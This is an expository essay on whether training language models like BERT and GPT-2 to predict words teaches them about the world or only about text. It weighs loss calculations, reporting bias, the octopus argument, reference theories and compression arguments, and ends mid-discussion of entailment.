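# Does training a model to predict words teach it about the world, or only about text?

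## What BERT and GPT-2 were trained to do, and what the question asks

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could fill a given place in a text. BERT (Google, 2018) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) are early examples that researchers have studied closely. The models behind current assistants go through a text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. Developers train language models on large collections of text that people wrote for other purposes, and nobody labels the sentences as true or false. The model predicts a word, and the training program checks which word the author used and adjusts the model slightly to make that word more probable in the same place next time.

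The resulting models still complete many sentences correctly. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write that language models acquire "knowledge of the world" by predicting the next word. In one of their examples, a model that completes "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf" has learned something about literature, or at least about how people write about literature. In another, a model may learn to expect "he" after "The professor said that", which is a pattern in what people have written and a poor guide to who is a professor. The same training produces both results, and researchers disagree about whether to call what the models learn knowledge of the world or knowledge of text.

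### Two ways of predicting a word

To process a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris," software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (we assume here that each word is one token). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and GPT-2 has one of 50,257. Each token is represented by a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which update the numbers at one position using information from other positions. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The last layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

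GPT-2 predicts the next word by giving a probability to each possible next token, based on the tokens before it. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" therefore provides several exercises. The model has to predict "capital" from "The", then "of" from "The capital", and so on until it has to predict "Paris" from "The capital of France is". The context always comes from the original text, even where the model would have guessed a different word. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, points out that the probability of an entire text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

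BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, a task called masked-word prediction. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) had the training program pick 15% of the token positions at random. The program replaces the token with a special mask symbol in 80% of these cases, replaces it with a random token in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in the remaining 10%. The model has to predict the original token every time. The mask symbol never appears when people later use BERT, so training with the symbol alone would have prepared it for the wrong kind of input. If the program hides "France" in "The capital of France is Paris", BERT can use the word "Paris" to the right of the gap. GPT-2 has only "The capital of" to go on, so it has to spread its probability over many countries. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage really followed another, but developers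 of later models dropped this task because it made little difference, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

The two models were also trained on different text. BERT's was about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. GPT-2's was some 8 million web pages that users of the website Reddit had linked to. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia and kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users. Radford and colleagues took the points as a sign that people had found a page interesting, educational "or just funny", and did not require the page to be accurate.

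Both models are updated in the same way after a prediction. Suppose that GPT-2, partway through training, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.1 after "The capital of France is", and the next word in the text is "Paris". *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) gives the resulting error signal, called the gradient, as each token's predicted probability minus its actual outcome, which is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. The gradient is therefore −0.5 for "Paris" and +0.1 for "Lyon". Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the score of "Paris" rises and the others fall, with larger decreases for tokens that had higher probabilities. Backpropagation then works out how each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers, 1.5 billion of them in GPT-2) affected the scores, and gradient descent adjusts every parameter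 slightly to match. If the next word had been "Lyon", the same procedure would have raised the score of "Lyon".

### What a fact is worth in bits

Training lowers a single number, the loss. It is the average surprise of the model at the tokens that actually occur:

loss = (1/N) × Σ −log₂ p(actual token | context)

N is the number of predictions, which means every position for GPT-2 and the selected 15% for BERT. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 1/2 costs one bit, and one at 1/4 costs two. (Software mostly uses the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.)

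If the model learns to raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.95, its loss on that token falls from 1 bit to about 0.07. This is the simplest sense in which prediction rewards learning a fact. But the loss falls only when "Paris" is the next word. Many authors continue "The capital of France is" with "a", "home" or "known", and the total probability left for all words other than "Paris" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. If their probabilities shrink in proportion, each becomes ten times less probable and adds an extra 3.3 bits of loss whenever it occurs. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if "Paris" follows more than about 78% of the time.

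A fact that helps the model predict one token in a million lowers its average loss by less than a millionth of a bit, a tiny fraction of that loss.

Here, an incentive is a reduction in loss that would come from learning something and that training can act on. The word doesn't imply that the model wants anything. The condition about training matters because gradient descent proceeds by small steps. If a complex computation would reduce the loss a lot once complete, but partial versions of it wouldn't reduce the loss at all, training may never find it.

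### When most documents are wrong

A fact about the world is true regardless of what people have written. For example, Canberra would be the capital of Australia even if every web page listed Sydney instead. The number of pages that list Sydney as the capital is a fact about text.

Now suppose that 70% of the documents with the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and 30% with "Canberra", and that nothing earlier in the documents helps to tell the two groups apart. The average cost of that one word depends on how the model divides its probability:

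| Probability of "Sydney" (false) | Probability of "Canberra" (true) | Average cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 3.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.35 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "Sydney" is 70%, its frequency in the documents. A model that had learned the truth and answered accordingly would have more than three times the loss. Averaged over the documents, the gradient equals the predicted probability minus the frequency, so it is zero when the prediction is 70%. Individual documents still push the prediction up or down at that point, but *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* shows that these pushes average to zero over the training text.

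An optimal predictor is an ideal model whose probabilities equal the true frequencies of the text, whatever computation that takes. It would give the falsehood a probability of 70%. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) uses such a predictor as the baseline for experiments with contradictory documents and writes that "models compress text, not reality". *PretrainRL* (2026) likewise treats the uneven frequency of facts in the training text as a main source of the falsehoods that models produce. When nearly all documents name the right city, matching them also means giving the right answer, so the objective does not inherently work against truth.

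The condition about context matters a lot. Suppose the wrong documents are all travel forum posts, the right ones all come from gazetteers, and the opening lines show which is which. An optimal predictor then gives "Sydney" a probability of nearly 100% on the forum and "Canberra" nearly 100% in the gazetteers, and the average loss drops from 0.88 bits to almost nothing. Training therefore rewards a model for learning which documents continue in which way, even when the continuation is wrong.

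The example also shows that calibration depends on what a probability is taken to be about. A forecaster is calibrated if the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true 70% of the time. The optimal predictor's 70% for "Sydney" is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the next word, but badly off as a degree of confidence about Australia.

### What the objective rewards, what an ideal needs, what a network learns

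People often run together three questions here, and answer one with evidence that bears on another.

The loss formula and the training text determine what the objective rewards, so we can work it out on paper, as in the Sydney and Canberra example.

An optimal predictor is an ideal with unlimited computation. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mentions that web text contains sums such as "17 + 34 =". If people mostly write the right answers, an optimal predictor must favour the right answers too, including for sums that don't occur in the training text. It is less obvious that it must add to do this, since a table with an entry for every possible context would give the same probabilities. It is therefore disputable whether accurate prediction requires a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules of what the data describe, which the model uses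 to make its predictions.

We have to find out by experiment what a finite network learns from a finite text by gradient descent. Radford and colleagues argued that any task that appears in text as a question with its answer is part of predicting the text, so a perfect predictor would also be perfect at the task. That left the problem of whether training could produce such a predictor in practice. GPT-2 was not a perfect predictor, and its predictions were still improving when its developers stopped training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

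More capable models have shown subtler gaps. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode a simple cipher without writing out intermediate steps. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable English and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding rule is the same in both cases. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) draws on earlier work to raise a similar concern, that next-word training may mostly teach a network how often words appear near one another, and may reward shortcuts that fail once the task changes. It proposes training the network to predict several tokens ahead.

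Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. The objective rewards knowledge of what water does to fire, but GPT-2 may not have learned it. Nor does GPT-2's writing about burning lakes show that the incentive was missing, since the network may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to learn what water does to fire.

### Looking inside, and the training that comes later

Researchers can test a network by giving it sentences to complete, as they did early on when they tested BERT with factual statements. They can also train a probe, a simple model that learns to read some property, such as a city's latitude, from the network's activations. If the probe works on cities it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in some form, but the network may not use it to predict anything.

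Researchers need a baseline for judging a probe's results, and they often use static word embeddings. A static word embedding is one fixed list of numbers per word, computed from co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other. "Bank" therefore has the same list whether it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution. Even these lists can capture some relationships between words. An explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that the distance and direction from "Italy" to "Rome" may resemble those from "France" to "Paris". If a probe can predict latitude about as well from static embeddings as from a large network's activations, its success with the network is little evidence that the network has learned anything beyond co-occurrence.

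Predicting text is also only the first stage, called pretraining, of building a current assistant. The later stages, called post-training, reward chosen kinds of answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe two of them. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it gets pairs of possible continuations, usually with a person's verdict on which is better, and training makes the preferred one more probable. This stage can reward truth, at least as far as the people judging the answers can recognise it. OpenAI published GPT-2 without any post-training, so it is a cleaner case than a current assistant for studying what prediction alone teaches.

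### Three answers

Some people think prediction teaches a model which words go together, and that its true sentences are true only because the people who wrote the training text knew things. Others think text contains so much information about the events and objects it describes that a model cannot keep lowering its loss without learning about them. CSET compares this to the way a person who knew some history would be better at predicting an interview with a historian. A third view is that the model learns to predict writers, and learns about the world through what those writers know, believe or pretend. This fits OpenAI's description of GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" in taking on the style and content of its prompt. People who agree on one of these views can still disagree about whether a model's sentence ever expresses a belief.

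## The case that predicting text teaches a model only about text

People who hold this view make two different claims. The first is that a model trained on text never connects its words to the things they stand for. The second is that text gives a distorted picture of the world, so a model that matches the text will get the world wrong. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a Victorian tide-predicting machine, made of gears and pulleys, understood nothing about the sea but still gave the right times for high water.

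The best-known slogan for this view is "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random, following probabilities). Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined it in 2021 for programs that string words together based on how words tend to combine, without reference to what the words mean. The argument behind the slogan comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

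### One side of a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what a speaker is trying to get across, which they call communicative intent. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intent that it can evoke. Understanding means getting from e to i. "Open the window!" is a string of characters, but the intent concerns a window in the room. Their argument then runs:

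1. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. Examples of one side of a relation don't carry enough information to learn the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

The argument depends most on its third step. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no examples of what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run a program and give the output. They also imagine giving a model English text and a pile of unrelated photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, and argue that this is because the training data lack what someone who knows Java or English has learned.

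The argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data in which people have labeled how sentences relate. The argument therefore applies to GPT-2 and to the pretraining of text-only models, but much less clearly to an assistant after post-training.

### The octopus

In their most famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

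The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it repeats something B used to write in similar exchanges: "Cool idea, great job!" A might well be satisfied with that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what A is talking about and cannot help.

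The catapult is meant to show that a fluent reply is poor evidence of understanding, because the listener supplies the meaning. This seems right, and is a good reason not to judge models by how natural they sound. The bear is meant to show that not having learned meaning will eventually affect what the octopus can do. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with a similar emergency, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

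The bear attack is the weaker part of the octopus story. The octopus has read only the messages of two islanders, who may never have discussed weapons, while a model trained on the web has read accounts by people who fought off bears. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant. People always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that memorising is the only alternative to knowing what the words stand for. A short program, for example, can add any two numbers without storing the sums. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take pure memorisation as the default hypothesis and reject it because language models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

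However, more reading wouldn't obviously help the octopus pick a coconut out of a heap of objects. It could learn that coconuts are brown and hairy, but it has never connected "brown" or "hairy" to anything either.

### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step of the argument. They point out that many words have meaning even though there is nothing to point at, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people pay for them and attach them to mail to get it delivered. According to this account, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in how its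 concept relates to other concepts, such as payment and delivery in the case of stamps. A model can learn many of these relations from text.

Text would contain them, Piantadosi and Hill argue, because human concepts produced it. Similarly, gravity produced the moon's movements, and we can work back from those movements to a theory of gravity. They describe text as a low-dimensional projection, like a shadow, of how people use concepts, and cite mathematical results that sometimes let us reconstruct a system with many dimensions from a one-dimensional record of it. Bender and Koller also call the islanders' messages a projection, of communicative intents, but conclude that reconstructing the intents from the messages alone is hopeless. The mathematics shows that a projection can preserve a lot of information, but not how much text preserves, which Piantadosi and Hill treat as a question for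 experiments.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", in the way that grammar reflects something about meaning. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether knowing only the relations among concepts counts as knowing meaning.

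### Words with a history

Another reply accepts that meaning requires words to refer to things, but denies that the speaker needs any contact with those things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts the claim to a friend. The claim is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still a claim about Peano. Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him is true of someone else. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be making a claim about anybody.

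Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that reference depends on such histories and on deference to experts. Putnam's example is someone who cannot tell elms from beeches but still refers to beeches with the word "beech". The strings in a model's training data also have such histories, whether or not the model has access to them. Mandelkern and Linzen think whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community. They find none of the usual reasons for excluding it convincing, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

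This reply is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They ask whether a model can learn how words connect to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words are connected to things at all. Luke's message also shows that referring to things implies little knowledge of them, since his words refer perfectly well even though what he wrote is wrong.

### Beliefs about tokens

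Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both replies. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that she has a concept of the animal and that this concept explains why she used the word.

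They argue that a model has nothing comparable because training rewards it at every step for predicting tokens. If it acquires any beliefs, they are "beliefs about the statistical correlations between tokens", and if it has any intention, it is to predict a token. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train stops, but on this view a model has stored only which tokens are likely to follow which.

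They answer the replies the same way. Kripke himself required a person who borrows a name to intend to use it as others do, so someone who calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't talking about the emperor. They argue that a model cannot have that intention. Relations among concepts don't help either, because the same pattern of relations can describe very different things. The rules for the word "and" also describe an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on, and the circuit isn't about anything.

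Near the end of the paper, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, whose speakers produce text with exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on that text would have exactly the same parameters as one trained on English, so the parameters can't determine which of the two languages the model's words belong to.

That seems correct, but it leaves a lot for a model to learn. If the speakers of the other language mostly write the truth, whatever they write about must have much the same structure as our world. For example, the pattern in our texts that records which cities lie close together would also appear in theirs, as a record of relations among something else. A model trained on either set of texts would have to capture that pattern to predict the text well.

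The argument about beliefs is also incomplete. Training scores only the predicted tokens, but this doesn't determine what a network computes to predict them. Piantadosi and Hill had already argued that one can't infer a model's meanings from its objective or training data, and has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about belief, replying that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model encodes "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true of static word embeddings and of the first step in a current model. But Millière and Buckner explain that later language models overcame this limitation by using the surrounding words, so the activations at "bat" can differ between the two texts.

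*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the language-technology researchers who took part agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The paper also describes a proposal by Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, to settle the question by studying what models represent internally. One way is to check whether a network's activations contain more than static embeddings do.

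### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

One objection to the Java example is that programmers publish tests along with their code. A test may set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so the text contains clues about what the code does. Ordinary prose contains similar clues because people tend to write sentences they believe. Bender and Koller reply that someone would have to build the learner to recognise and interpret the tests.

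*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) investigates how much an ideal learner could learn from assertions. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct answer. After a finite number of questions, it must settle on a representation of each expression. These representations must be enough to tell whether two expressions have the same value in any possible context.

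They proved that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. It then uses that string's place in the order as the representation. "2+6" and "4+4" both lead to "8", so they get the same representation.

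If values can change with context, success can be impossible. The proof uses a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden constant M, which can be any whole number or infinity. Each program checks whether some number n is smaller than M, and the learner has to know when the result is the same as "True". Suppose the learner has asked about various numbers up to 1,000 and the check has always come out true. M could still be either infinity or 1,001. The check at 1,001 is true in the first case and false in the second, but the learner has the same evidence in both, so it will give the same answer and be wrong in one of them. However many questions it asks, the same problem arises at some larger number.

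The result depends on having infinitely many candidate languages, no limit on n, and no tolerance for error. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find where the check starts to fail by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder than code because the meaning of words such as "that" can depend on circumstances outside the text.

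The proof probably doesn't reveal a weakness specific to text. Someone who could run the programs would see only whether the check came out true for the numbers they tried, which the learner can also find out by asking questions. They would have the same problem unless someone told them M. The positive result is also limited because it assumes the answers are always correct, and real text contains false assertions.

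### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

These arguments all concern meaning, and a model that failed every test of meaning could still be a good source of facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this. They hold that if someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that bats can, the word "bat" has no meaning in the answer. The reader still learns something true, by treating the answer as though a competent speaker had written it and so giving it what they call ersatz meaning. Learning meaning would not be enough to learn facts either. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what speakers intend to communicate with the truth, because speakers can be mistaken or lie.

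The argument about facts is older and rests on counting. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, studied programs that collected general knowledge from text and often treated frequent claims as more likely to be true. They compared how often things happen with how often people write about them, using word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. People "was late" 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. For crashes they could compare the text with American transport statistics for 2006:

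| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of such crashes in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Per mile, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as an aeroplane, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias and explain it by how people communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows, like the fact that a man has two legs. People also write about what interests them, such as murders and plane crashes. Some knowledge hardly ever gets written down because everyone learned it before they could talk, for example that solid objects tend to keep their shape.

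Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching this distorted record, just as it rewards matching the 70% of documents that name Sydney. Here, though, the frequencies would be wrong even if every sentence in the training text were true. This supports the claim that prediction teaches only about text better than the octopus thought experiment does, because it follows directly from the training objective.

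But text also contains information that corrects the bias. Gordon and Van Durme themselves suggest looking at what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Even their crash rates came from text, in a government publication. A program that could read that publication would rank the dangers correctly, even though counting mentions of crashes gives the wrong ranking.

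As with the travel forum and the gazetteers, a model may learn both patterns. It would then give the right crash rates when a question resembles a safety report, but overestimate how often planes crash when completing a news story. Reporting bias is most damaging for knowledge that writers neither state nor imply anywhere, because a model can't recover it by paying attention to context.

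## The case that predicting text well requires learning about the world

Gordon and Van Durme's sentence about the dropped glass contains a trace of how glasses usually behave. People who disagree with the octopus story argue that text is full of such traces, and that a model can't keep getting better at prediction without using them to work out what people were writing about.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a model trained to predict human text could match people but perhaps never surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that the model learns statistics, but said that to compress them it has to understand what in the world produces them.

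### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever gave his best-known example in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. A model that considered eight suspects equally likely would have a loss of three bits on the name, while a model that had solved the case would have a loss near zero. Sutskever concluded that better prediction of such words goes with better understanding of the text.

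A network can also improve its guess at the culprit without solving the case. Crime writers rarely pick the most obvious suspect, and the training text may include reviews that give away the ending. The example shows that the training objective rewards following the plot, but not that a network that predicts the right name has followed it.

Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world", much as Piantadosi and Hill call it a projection of how people use concepts. As early evidence, he cited a network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Nobody had labeled the reviews, but a reviewer's opinion affects many of the words that follow, so tracking that opinion helps the network predict them.

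He also argued that text conveys some of what people learn by seeing. Models trained only on text can correctly place red closer to orange than to blue. He said that visual information enters text slowly, so learning it takes a lot of text. People hear about a billion words in a lifetime, whereas a network can learn from trillions. He therefore thinks that learning from text instead of images takes more data but does not strictly limit what a model can learn. The colour example supports his view for relations between colours, but it leaves open whether any amount of text could convey what red looks like, which is the part of meaning that the octopus lacked.

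Sutskever told Huang that pretraining teaches a model how a random piece of internet text would continue, and that a truthful assistant requires a further stage of training.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, disputes the assumption behind Patel's question, that a model which learns from human text needs no more ability than the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page on which every line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To write a line, someone picks 59 and 61, multiplies them and types "3599, 59, 61". A model that reads from left to right sees 3599 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them. Factoring is easy for small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to factor such products on an ordinary computer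 when they have many hundreds of digits, although multiplying the primes takes a moment.

Most of his other examples concern events. Scientists run an experiment and then write up the results, which may include numbers they couldn't have predicted themselves. A model has to assign a probability to those numbers before it reads them. The same is true of a news story about a surprising event. Human mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make, because predicting which arithmetic error a particular person will make requires knowing a good deal about that person.

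These examples show that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model has become as capable as the writers. They are much weaker evidence about what a model will learn, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. An incentive, as defined earlier, has to be one that training can act on, and here training has little to act on because a partly learned factoring method usually predicts no better than no method. A network can lower its loss more easily by memorising common lines or by spreading its probability over numbers of the right length.

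### Rain and umbrellas

In a small example, we can calculate when a hidden cause is worth learning. Suppose each document in a training text consists of reports by different people about the same day, and each report is either "umbrella" or "no umbrella". It rains on half the days. Each report is "umbrella" with probability 0.9 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days. The word "rain" never occurs.

The first report is equally likely to be either, so it costs 1 bit. If it is "umbrella", the probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the next report is also "umbrella" is then

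0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the average cost of the second report falls from 1 bit to about 0.68. (By symmetry, the cost is the same after "no umbrella".)

However, a model could achieve the same reduction without representing rain, using only a table of word pairs that records that "umbrella" follows "umbrella" 82% of the time. The table's predictions go wrong at the third report. After two reports of "umbrella", the probability of rain is almost 0.99 and the probability of a third "umbrella" is 0.89, but the table still gives 0.82. After "umbrella" and then "no umbrella", the evidence cancels out and the probability that the next report is "umbrella" is 0.5, but the table gives 0.18.

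| Report | Average cost with a table of word pairs (bits) | Average cost with an estimate of rain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Fourth | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Someone who knew the weather for certain would still pay 0.47 bits per report, because reports don't always match the weather.

A bigger table could predict as well as a model that estimates the odds of rain, but it would need a separate entry for every possible sequence of earlier reports. That is 2ⁿ entries after n reports, or more than a million after 20. Because the order of the reports doesn't matter, a model only needs a running count d, the number of "umbrella" reports minus the number of "no umbrella" reports, which has just 21 possible values after 20 reports. The odds of rain are 9 to the power of d, and the model can calculate its prediction from those odds.

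The big table and the running count give identical probabilities and therefore have the same loss, so the reason to prefer the count comes from limits on the model and its data. A small network has no room for a million separate entries, and a finite text won't contain most of the sequences often enough to fill in the table. But every document helps a model learn to use the count. The advantage grows if the documents also mention wet roads and cancelled cricket matches, because a single estimate of rain helps predict all of them.

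The count would be just as useful if the hidden cause were something else, such as an editor who told the reporters on some days to write about umbrellas. The model would have learned that one hidden cause with two states affects all the reports. Only further text could connect that cause to clouds and puddles.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's remark about compressing statistics refers to an exact mathematical link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts text into a program that compresses files. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on. For "umbrella, umbrella", the interval shrinks to 0.5 and then to 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 of its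 original width. The program stores a number inside the final interval, and a recipient with the same model can use that number to repeat the divisions and recover the text.

Wide intervals need fewer digits. The number of bits is about −log₂ of the final width, which equals the sum of −log₂ p over all tokens, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. This sum is the loss added up instead of averaged. With unlimited-precision arithmetic, rounding adds less than two bits for the entire text, according to the formula in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress text well. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces discussion of this link to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in 1948.

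The link between prediction and compression holds for every predictor, so it can't by itself show that a model knows anything about the world. The program gzip compresses files by finding repeated strings, and nobody thinks it understands them. Sutskever's argument also assumes that, beyond some point, the best way to compress human text is to represent what the text is about. Language models compress much better than programs like gzip, which somewhat supports his argument. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) cites earlier work in which Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, clearly outperformed gzip.

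But that comparison leaves out the size of the model. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* divides the full description of a text into two parts, the bits that describe the model and the bits that encode the text with the model's help. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla would take up 140 gigabytes, so the two parts together are shorter only for enormous amounts of text. The umbrella tables also count towards the first part. At 10 bits per entry, the table for 20 reports takes about 10 million bits, while a rule for keeping a count fits into a few lines of code, so the full description is shorter with the hidden cause. The training loss includes only the second part, so pressure towards short descriptions has to come from the limited size of the network and from how it learns. Even then, the shortest description of a text needn't be true, a problem Krestnikov examines in experiments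 with contradictory documents.

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) defends a philosophical version of Sutskever's view. He argues that models learn much as experimenters do, by finding out which circumstances make a difference. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" differ in one word and continue differently, while "France's capital is" continues like the first. With enough variety in the training text, a model can learn which words affect what follows. Pietsch holds that the resulting structure matches causal relations in the world if the training text is "adequately chosen". This condition is important because an experimenter changes something and observes what happens, while a model learns only how people's writing changes. Gordon and Van Durme's counts of plane crashes show how much what people write can differ from what happens.

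### What follows from having two cats

The umbrella example has one hidden cause and two possible reports. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved a comparable result about the meaning of sentences, specifically about entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

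The argument begins with very simple speakers, who pick at random from all the sentences they believe. After saying x, a speaker can always repeat x, but can say y only if they believe y too. If x entails y, everyone who believes x also believes y, so "x y" is exactly as frequent in the text as "x x". If some people believe x without believing y, "x y" is less frequent. So one can tell whether x entails y by comparing the two frequencies.

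Real people don't choose their sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. This follows Grice's idea that people avoid telling listeners what they already know. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(x y) / p(x, end) = p(y y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. The right side measures how readily people say y when it adds nothing, because they have just said it. The left side measures how readily they say it after x. Suppose that writers are 100 times more likely to stop after "I have a cat" than to repeat it. If they are also 100 times more likely to stop after "I have two cats" than to add "I have a cat", the addition is just as redundant, and the first sentence entails the second. If they are only five times more likely to stop after "I have two pets"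 than to add "I have a cat", the addition tells the listener something new.

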